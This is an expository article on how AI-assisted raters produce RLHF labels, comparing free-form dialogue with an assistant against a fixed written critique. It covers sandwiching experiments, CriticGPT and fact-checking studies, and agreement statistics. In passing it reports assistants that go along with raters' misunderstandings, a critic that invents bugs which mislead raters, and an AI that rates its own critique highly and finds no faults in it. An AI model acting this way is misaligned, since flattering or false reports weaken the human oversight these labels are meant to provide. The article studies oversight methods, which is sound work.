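# Reproducibility and auditability of labels produced through rater–AI dialogue

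## How a label is made with an AI assistant's help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score an AI model's outputs, and developers train the model on the recorded judgments, called labels. The method suits tasks such as summarising a text or replying considerately, where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it in a formula. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one stage in a longer training process.

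A rater may work alone or with an AI assistant. Some raters read a fixed critique, which an AI system writes once about the output and every rater sees unchanged. Others hold a free-form dialogue, choosing what to ask the assistant and when to stop. Under a set protocol, which lies between these formats, the rater still questions the assistant, but rules fix in advance what to ask, how to check the answers and when to give a verdict. The format affects whether two raters give the same output the same label, and how much an outsider can later learn about how they chose it.

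### From labels to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the process for summaries of Reddit posts. Raters read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. From these choices the team trained a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives each summary a single number, r. The difference between two scores yields a predicted probability that a rater will prefer summary A to summary B:

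P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two summaries have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring summary to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The answer model, the AI whose output the raters are judging, then writes new summaries. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the answer model drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

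Developers vary this recipe. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats pooling several raters' labels as its own step, and notes that methods such as direct preference optimisation train the answer model on preference data without a separate reward model. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline, people label a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those labels produce a larger "silver" set. In all these versions the label holds very little information, and nothing that the rater read, asked or doubted before choosing it enters the formula above.

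Raters need help because outputs are becoming harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues observed that a summarising model's invented facts are easy to spot and do little harm, but expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Committees of three unassisted raters reached the correct answer on 62.5% of the items. The team chose tasks on which AI models also fail often, so the figure measures accuracy on hard cases and is weak evidence about everyday rating.

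On some tasks, AI is already more accurate than individual human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested raters on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters judged the facts correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. Jain and colleagues use "rater assistance" to mean giving people an AI system that can point out flaws in an output or take over parts of the rating task.

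Such help can improve raters' work, but they still miss many flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when shown up to eight machine-written critiques. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, however, assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors than unassisted raters did.

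### One summary, two formats

Suppose the answer model has written two summaries of a long article about a town council meeting. According to Summary A, which reads smoothly, the council approved a night bus, but paragraph nine of the article shows that it approved money to study one. Summary B is clumsier but gets this right. Three raters, Ruth, Omar and Lena, must each record which summary is better.

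In the fixed-critique format, all three raters read the same few sentences, which praise Summary A's style and point out that paragraph nine mentions only a study. Ruth and Lena look up the paragraph, find the critique correct and choose B. Omar thinks the error is minor and chooses A. All three have the same facts, so Omar disagrees with the others about how much an error should count.

Now suppose each of them questions the assistant instead. Ruth asks whether the article supports every claim in Summary A. The assistant quotes paragraph nine, and Ruth chooses B. Omar asks which summary covers more of the meeting. The assistant correctly answers A, and Omar chooses A without learning of the problem. Lena asks about the night bus, and the assistant wrongly replies that the council approved it. She finds paragraph nine and pastes it into the conversation, the assistant corrects its answer,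 and she chooses B.

Both formats yielded two labels for B and one for A, so a reward model would learn the same thing from either set. But Omar had judged the error when he labeled with the fixed critique, and he didn't know about it when he labeled after the dialogue. The fixed critique could also cause a shared error, because if it had missed the night bus, all three raters might have missed it too.

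Existing datasets rarely let an analyst tell these cases apart. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an analyst typically gets the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier. Reconstructing the labels in the example would require saving a good deal more.

| What to save | Fixed critique | Free-form dialogue |
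|---|---|---|
| The task | Article, both summaries, their order on the screen, instructions to the rater | The same |
| The assistant's contribution | The text of the critique, once for all raters | Every message of every session, in order |
| How the assistant produced it | Model version, prompt and sampling settings on the day of writing | The same for each session, with any documents or search results the assistant drew on |
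| The rater's conduct | Which points the rater used, edited or rejected | The rater's questions and challenges, and when the rater stopped |
| The outcome | Rater's identifier, time, label, any stated reasons | The same |

Saunders and colleagues published much of this for their experiment, including the critiques offered to raters, those the raters used or wrote, the ratings and the planted flaws. But even with a complete transcript, no one can tell whether Ruth opened the article unless the software also logs reading.

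### Four questions inside "reproducible"

Calling a label reproducible may mean that the same rater would give it again. To test this, researchers show a rater an old item after a delay and count how often the new label matches the old one. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen raters this way on four language tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive. After two weeks, the raters agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time on average. Earlier raters had disagreed on these items, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary material.

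People also change their preferences between AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. These raters had no assistant whose replies could change between sittings, so some of the variation in labels from dialogue would occur even without dialogue.

The simplest measure of whether raters agree is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, averaged over pairs of raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of a forerunner of ChatGPT, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

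Dialogue also raises the question of whether a new session would lead to the same verdict. Omar might start another conversation tomorrow, happen to ask about the night bus, and choose B even though his taste and standards haven't changed. With a fixed critique, the first two questions already cover this, because the rater would read the same text in a second session.

An assistant can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. For 280 of the 1,918 sentences, that verdict came up in at most 62% of the usable runs, so a rater who asked once about one of them would often have received a different verdict. A critique written in advance is still partly random, but every rater sees the same one.

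### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw percentages flatter raters who use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares the observed agreement between two raters, P_o, with the agreement P_e that chance alone would produce, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose Ruth and Omar each check 100 summaries and each call 90 of them accurate and 10 flawed. They agree on 84 summaries, calling 82 accurate and 2 flawed. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the summaries, so κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Kappa is low despite the 84% agreement because they agree on only 2 of the 10 summaries that each calls flawed. If each had called half the summaries flawed, the same 84% agreement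 would have given a kappa of 0.68.

The effect also appears in real data. When raters graded engineering documents for relevance in *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), one pair agreed on 76.7% of items with a kappa of 0.51, while another pair agreed on 77.2% but had a kappa of only 0.36.

Kappa handles only two raters at a time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes Krippendorff's alpha for larger groups with gaps in the data. Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.33 among people scoring how similar pairs of AI responses were in meaning. Individual raters in the same study were highly consistent when they later saw pairs again in reverse order, so raters can evidently be consistent with themselves and still disagree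 with each other.

None of these statistics corrects for raters relying on a common source. If three raters agree because they all trusted one critique, kappa is the same as if each had found the flaw independently. A higher kappa when all raters see the same critique is therefore weak evidence that the critique has improved anyone's judgment.

### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable to the extent that someone producing it again would get the same result, and valid to the extent that it matches the truth or the quality it is meant to record. James warns that high agreement establishes only reliability, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce such agreement. If the critique had omitted the night bus and all three raters had chosen A, their labels would have been perfectly reliable but wrong.

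A rater can be consistent and still measure something other than what the developer had in mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The paper also reports an inconsistent rater in a public dataset, who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Probably none of those scores recorded a settled preference.

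Low reliability limits validity. When questions have one right answer, two raters who disagree cannot both be correct, so if they disagree on 30% of the items, their error rates must average at least 15%. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, because raters can make the same mistakes. In training, scattered disagreement can partly average out, but the reward model learns a shared error as if it were a preference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper by some of RLHF's developers, cautions that success with the raters who supplied the labels shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what matters.

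### Three kinds of audit

In an audit, someone other than the rater checks how a label came about and whether it is justified. The easiest way is to read the record. An auditor who opened Omar's transcript would see within a minute that the night bus never came up. Saunders and colleagues did something close to this when they asked the writers of the misleading summaries, who knew where the flaws were, to check whether other raters had caught them in their critiques. Most auditors don't know in advance where the flaw is and must find it themselves.

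In another kind of audit, a new rater judges from the saved material without seeing the original label. With a fixed critique, this nearly repeats the original labeling, because the new rater has everything the first one had. With a dialogue, the new rater has to rely on questions the first rater chose. A person who read only the summaries and Omar's transcript might well choose A too, which would show that the conversation supported the verdict, but not that the verdict was right. If the new rater also has the article, the audit may expose the error, but then it tests more than the conversation.

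In the most demanding audit, the same rater or another one repeats the whole session with the assistant. Only this kind of audit shows how much a verdict depended on the course of one conversation. It requires a working copy of the original assistant, which may no longer be available. If the new verdict differs, the cause is hard to identify because the rater, the questions and the assistant's replies may all have changed. To separate these causes, an auditor would have to repeat the session many times while holding some of them fixed, for instance by sending Omar's exact questions to the assistant again and comparing the replies.

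## The case for letting raters question the assistant freely

A fixed critique is easier to save and re-run than a conversation, so the case for free questioning depends on whether it helps raters judge better. Supporters argue that raters know what they do not understand and can ask about it, while a critique written in advance has to suit every rater. Questions can also expose contradictions that raters would miss in a single polished text.

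### Asking about what one does not understand

Suppose the fixed critique of Summary A had pointed out that the council funded a "feasibility study". Ruth might not know the term, think it meant the first stage of the bus service, and choose A. Lena might know the term but wonder whether the council approved the bus itself later in the meeting. In a conversation, each could clear this up by asking one question. A fixed critique that answered every such question would be long, and most of it would be useless to any one reader.

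Research on tutoring supports part of this argument. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments in which students learned physics either in dialogue with a human or computer tutor or from texts that covered the same content. Students who had never taken college physics learned much more from dialogue than from reading when the material was meant for students who had. When the material suited their level, dialogue had no reliable advantage. Raters checking the work of a model that knows more than they do resemble the novices studying advanced material, so they may have the most to gain from dialogue. But the tutors in these experiments knew the physics and led the questioning, whereas a rater has to lead the questioning of an assistant that may be wrong.

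That difference matters because people who are out of their depth often ask too few questions. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, had 60 undergraduates think aloud while reading a manual for a text editor, a type of program new to them. Half had first received brief training on a similar editor. With an easy manual, the novices asked about more concepts than the trained students, an average of 15.1 against 5.9. With a hard manual, they asked about fewer, 12.5 against 15.3. Miyake and Norman's explanation is that people need some framework of knowledge before they can notice a gap in it. Omar's session shows a simpler version of the problem, because Summary A read smoothly and nothing in it prompted him to ask about the night bus.

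People who work with AI predictions want to ask questions. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 doctors and policy researchers, of whom 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an AI system's explanation and 23 disliked being unable to ask questions of their own. But a format that people like may not make them more accurate. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people AI advice on loan applications, with explanations in either a dashboard or a conversation. The conversation somewhat increased users' understanding and trust, but both groups accepted too much wrong advice, and this was worse when a language model ran the conversation.

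### Catching contradictions

An AI system writing one text in support of a false claim can make every sentence fit that claim. If a rater keeps asking for details, the system has to produce new statements, and some of them may conflict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, saw such conflicts when 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One participant had to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, checked the separate facts over three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

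Successes like this were uncommon. Kim and colleagues had the participants repeat their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases the final answer stayed the same, though most of those answers were already right. In the other three cases a wrong answer became right, and in two of these ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time.

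The team then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who read responses prepared in advance. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. People evidently act on contradictions they notice. But these participants saw only one response to each question and could not converse with the AI, so the experiment does not show whether dialogue brings out more contradictions than a fixed text contains.

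### The sandwiching experiment

The practice of producing labels by letting raters question an assistant freely goes back to work at Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Such systems are hard to study directly because no one can reliably tell when the supervisors have made a mistake.

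The team adopted a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that specialists can do but that non-specialists and the model both often get wrong on their own. The non-specialists then try to get reliable results with the model's help, and specialists take no part until they check the outcome at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to non-experts who direct AI systems that write software.

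Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so that they needed no specialists to do the checking. Their participants answered the questions themselves instead of judging a finished output, but a developer could use such answers as labels. The questions came from two sets:

- **MMLU** consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The team expected the assistant to know many facts that the participants did not, but to be poor at combining them.
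- **QuALITY** tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The team allowed only five minutes per question, so participants had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each set. The team dropped one person from each group for scoring too well unaided (84% and 89%), because the design requires people who need help. The remaining four in each group answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided condition.

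Participants saw a chat window, the question with its four options, and a five-step confidence scale. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. It did not automatically receive the question, so participants decided what to tell it. A reset button cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it visible to the participant. After each answer, the software showed the correct one.

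| Percentage of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, four votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the assistant, four votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
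| Specialists, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the assistant, people scored 18 percentage points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than people working alone. They also beat the assistant's best solo score by about ten points on each set, but with four people and 100 questions, that lead is less certain than the gain over working alone.

Combining the four participants' votes, weighted by confidence, suggests how much their mistakes overlapped. On MMLU, voting added almost nine points when people worked alone but less than three when they had the assistant. This is consistent with the assistant having told several of them the same false things, though the sample is too small to establish it. On QuALITY, voting added nine points with the assistant, so the participants' remaining mistakes must often have been on different questions.

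Help also affected how well people judged their own accuracy. On QuALITY, where they could search the story to check the assistant's claims, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with help than without. On MMLU, where they had nothing to check against, help made the match worse. When the combined MMLU vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

No one in the experiment read a fixed critique, so these figures do not separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of getting the assistant's information in any form. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and questioned whether skilful questioning explained the success.

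### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets per question on MMLU, and 6.3 turns with hardly any resets on the timed QuALITY questions. Bowman and colleagues used the transcripts and participants' notes to identify several strategies that participants had found helpful. They did not test the strategies separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

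Many participants asked for definitions and single facts before asking for help with the whole question. In one MMLU question, a farmer sells land on condition that later owners build only single-family homes on lots of at least two acres, and the participant must name this kind of condition. The assistant first called it a "restrictive covenant", which was not among the options. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then asked which would fit. The assistant correctly chose the negative covenant.

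With the definitions in hand, the participant could judge whether that choice made sense. Asking in this order also means the assistant commits to an answer later. One participant wrote that this prevented them from getting "primed into believing false answers". But the strategy fails if the facts are false and the rater cannot check them, or if they are true but irrelevant. In a QuALITY session, a participant asked for the excerpt showing what a character had lost by spending a night in a pleasure chamber. The assistant replied that a pirate had escaped, and quoted two paragraphs as evidence that never mention an escape. A rater who checked only that the quotation was real would have missed the problem.

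Participants also turned each option into a true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one. The instructions had warned them that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake could affect every later answer. Resetting the conversation prevents this. If the assistant accepts two options that cannot both be right, the rater knows that at least one of its answers is wrong.

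Asking the assistant again in a fresh conversation works best when its mistakes are random. If it accepted a false claim one time in five, independently each time, it would accept the claim in all of three fresh conversations less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if it has learned a misconception, it may repeat the mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that language models had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Across nine models, the larger ones made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Asking the same assistant again may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that better models still make.

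A second assistant might help more. Of the questions on which one model in the study made self-consistent errors, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Bowman and colleagues published a session in which asking the assistant separate questions failed. The participant had to say which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. In one conversation, the assistant ranked democratic leadership first, authoritarian second and laissez-faire last. In another, it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. These answers contradict each other, but both put authoritarian leadership below some form of shared leadership, and the participant chose "democratic". Asking separate questions had exposed the contradiction, but the participant either missed it or thought it unimportant.

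Participants asked the assistant to reason step by step, for instance by stating a formula and then doing each calculation. This gives the rater something to check and can also improve the assistant's answer. Participants learned to trust most of the assistant's factual statements but to be wary of long chains of reasoning, especially those involving arithmetic.

An unreliable assistant can defeat this strategy by giving plausible steps towards a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues point out that the reasons a model gives for its answer may not be how it reached that answer. They also found that explanations make people accept right and wrong answers alike, which suggests that asking for reasoning could do harm when the rater cannot check the steps.

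Challenging a faulty step also carries the risk that the assistant will agree with a rater who is wrong. The participants found that it reliably changed its view when they corrected it, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. When Lena pasted paragraph nine into her conversation, the assistant withdrew its claim about the night bus. It might have done so just as readily if she had misread the paragraph, so her label deserves trust because she found the evidence, and the assistant's agreement adds little.

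### Limits of the experiment

Bowman and colleagues called their method a "trivial baseline strategy" and did not consider it reliable enough for high-stakes use. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which strategies worked, and raters on real tasks rarely get such feedback. The feedback does not seem to have helped much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The study also dropped the two best performers, which made it harder to notice cases where the assistant fails to help.

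The tasks also favoured the method. Each question had one right answer, and the web contains many similar questions, so the format had probably appeared in the assistant's training data. Raters judging a long report or a piece of software have no list of four options to test one by one. The method also draws out only what the assistant will say when asked, which may not be all the information it has.

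Finally, Bowman and colleagues measured how accurate the participants' answers were but did not train a model on them to see what it would learn. That could depend on which mistakes remained. An answer model trained on labels like the one from the leadership session would learn the assistant's misconception as if a person had confirmed it.

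## The case for showing every rater the same written critique

In the session about leadership styles, the assistant's misconception came up only because of what the participant happened to ask, so nobody could have caught it beforehand. With a fixed critique, a developer can check the claims against the source before any rater sees them, and correct the critique or throw it away.

A developer can also judge the critique separately from the rater. Suppose an AI system writes three critiques of Summary A, and only one mentions the night bus. Anyone who knows about the error can pick the best critique before Ruth, Omar and Lena start work. If Omar reads it and still chooses A, the cause must be how he read it or how he weighed the error. After a free-form dialogue, it is harder to tell whether the mistake came from the assistant's answers or Omar's questions.

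Because a written critique stays the same, developers can show it to any number of raters, or change one sentence and see whether the labels change. The best argument for the format is that developers can find out how a critique affects labels and then improve the critique, and this holds even if a good conversation sometimes works better.

### Critiques of summaries

The approach goes back to Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected over 6,000 questions about short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as a story's setting. They trained a language model to answer by imitating human-written summaries, then trained the same model to imitate critiques that raters wrote of its summaries. Raters also marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and useful, and the team used these marks to train the model to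 score each critique's helpfulness.

In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary and scored it from 1 to 7. For each text, some raters worked alone and others saw the model's critiques, sorted by helpfulness. They could copy these critiques into their own lists with a click. Assisted raters found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters. They also gave lower scores, averaging 4.9 rather than 5.6, and took about as long as the unassisted raters.

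A lower score may not be more accurate, because raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied and may have accepted some bad ones. To check, the team asked the writers of the deliberately misleading summaries to judge the criticisms of their work. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of those from raters working alone. Assisted raters also made more valid criticisms per summary, 0.96 against 0.62. The extra flaws they found were therefore mostly real, although many were minor.

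The evidence that the critiques would improve labels for RLHF, which usually come from comparisons, is weaker. The team had first asked raters to choose between summaries, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five unassisted raters. Critiques by people made individual raters more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The main experiment also cannot show whether a shared critique makes raters agree, because only one rater saw each set of critiques.

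### CriticGPT and what followed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's next critic, a model from the GPT-4 family called CriticGPT, to find errors in ChatGPT's programs. To get programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the team used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

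CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that raters sometimes chose a wrong label after reading about an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues therefore tried teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. The contractors helped mainly by removing false claims, and they deleted comments more often than they added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone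 and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

In another test, closer to ordinary labeling, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer thought the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6% of cases. Selection may explain part of this difference, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some of the changes may also have been mistakes, because nobody knew the correct ratings.

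McAleese and colleagues found that critiques made no significant difference to how accurately contractors chose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques covered both solutions and came from an early version of the critic. This result is a serious weakness in the case for critiques, because reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs.

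OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build such critics into its labeling process. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that earlier research such as CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. OpenAI's newer reviewer can look through a whole codebase and run programs. The team tuned it to raise few false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

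This reviewer helps engineers decide whether to accept a change and does not help raters produce labels. Trębacz and colleagues describe automated checks for training that have the opposite priority, which is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They also warn that teams may come to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The best evidence on what a fixed text should contain comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. Software confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The team saved one output for each sentence and showed different parts of it to different groups of raters.

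They began by dividing the work between people and AI. They took the agreement among the fact-checker's repeated runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used the raters' votes for these sentences and kept the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the cases:

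(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The team then tried to help the raters with the uncertain sentences, even though the AI was less accurate on these than the raters were. They compared nine forms of help with working alone, using a separate group of about 72 people for each of the ten conditions. The table shows three of the conditions.

| Percentage of labels correct on the 280 uncertain sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
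|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The 45% is an estimate derived from the other figures. Of the nine forms of help, only search results with selected quotations made raters significantly more accurate overall. Search results alone left accuracy at 68.7%, so choosing the relevant passages seems to have been the useful part of the AI's work.

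### Why verdicts misled raters and quotations did not

A rater who sees the AI's verdict can agree without working out an answer, whereas quotations leave the rater to decide what they show. The AI's verdict was wrong on about two in five of the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when it was right and lost slightly more when it was wrong.

Quotations may also help when the verdict is wrong, because an AI can find the right passage and then misread it. Suppose the AI quotes the article's statement that the council "approved money to study a night bus", and concludes that the council approved the bus. If Ruth sees only the quotation, she may well notice the word "study". If she also sees the verdict, she may not read closely enough to notice it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been sound, but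 they did not check this for each quotation.

The interface warned raters that the AI's verdict could be wrong, but this did not solve the problem. One group saw the verdict and the AI's confidence score, which was low for all these sentences, but no evidence or reasoning. Where the AI was wrong, this group did significantly worse than people without help. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse where the AI was wrong, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another test, the team doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse on its mistakes than raters without help.

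These findings support giving every rater the same material, but they are evidence against using critiques that state a conclusion. The most successful text contained only search results and quotations, with no assessment of the sentence. None of the groups could question the fact-checker, so the study does not show whether quotations would have helped more or less than a conversation.

### How the benefit faded with practice

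Jain and colleagues then collected more labels from raters who saw the quotations, so they could combine several votes on each uncertain sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority 84.5%. With these votes on the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

That is two points better than with unassisted raters, but the quotations may not explain the whole improvement. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one, while the unassisted votes came from the first round, when raters had less practice. The team also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences it reported results on, which may make both combined figures look better than they would on new material.

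Raters improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly better than the less practised raters who had seen the quotations. Showing the quotations no longer measurably changed accuracy. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

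Perhaps the raters had learned to find the kind of evidence the AI had been giving them. A developer who uses a fixed text should therefore keep testing whether it still helps. The fixed format makes this easier. The form of help had not changed between rounds, so the difference must have come mainly from the raters. If they had been questioning an assistant instead, more practised raters would also have asked different questions and received different help.

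Quotations also suited fact-checking, where much of the work is finding a source. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to extend the approach to nine datasets that included expert-level questions, long texts and tests of deception (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). On questions where the AI was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

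People and AI together scored 69.3% on the full test set, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, but the study was too small to establish that this difference was real. Part of the difficulty was deciding which questions to give to people. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so a developer could not have used it to find the cases that most needed a human check.

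### When everyone reads the same mistake

The main objection is that a fixed critique can mislead every rater in the same way, and shared errors do more damage in training than scattered ones. If the critique left out the night bus, Ruth, Omar and Lena would have no assistant to ask about the council's decision, and their agreement would look like confirmation. McAleese and colleagues similarly warned that critics could remove some human biases from labels but add new, consistent ones.

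Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that shared suggestions strongly influenced people's labels. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked without help, and others saw an AI's suggested labels. People who saw the suggestions did not work faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the AI's labels. The majority labels moved towards the AI's choices, so the AI scored better when the researchers used those majority labels as the answer key. The suggestions came without reasons, and a critique that gave people something to check might have had a different effect.

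A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) came closer to the fixed-critique format. Four people rated a conference paper from the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The range was narrower, as the objection predicts, but a single paper is weak evidence. The AI also rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it, which suggests that developers should not leave a system to inspect its own critiques.

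A critique that looks thorough can still have gaps. When the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried out AI-written reviews, survey respondents rated them as more thorough than human reviews. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

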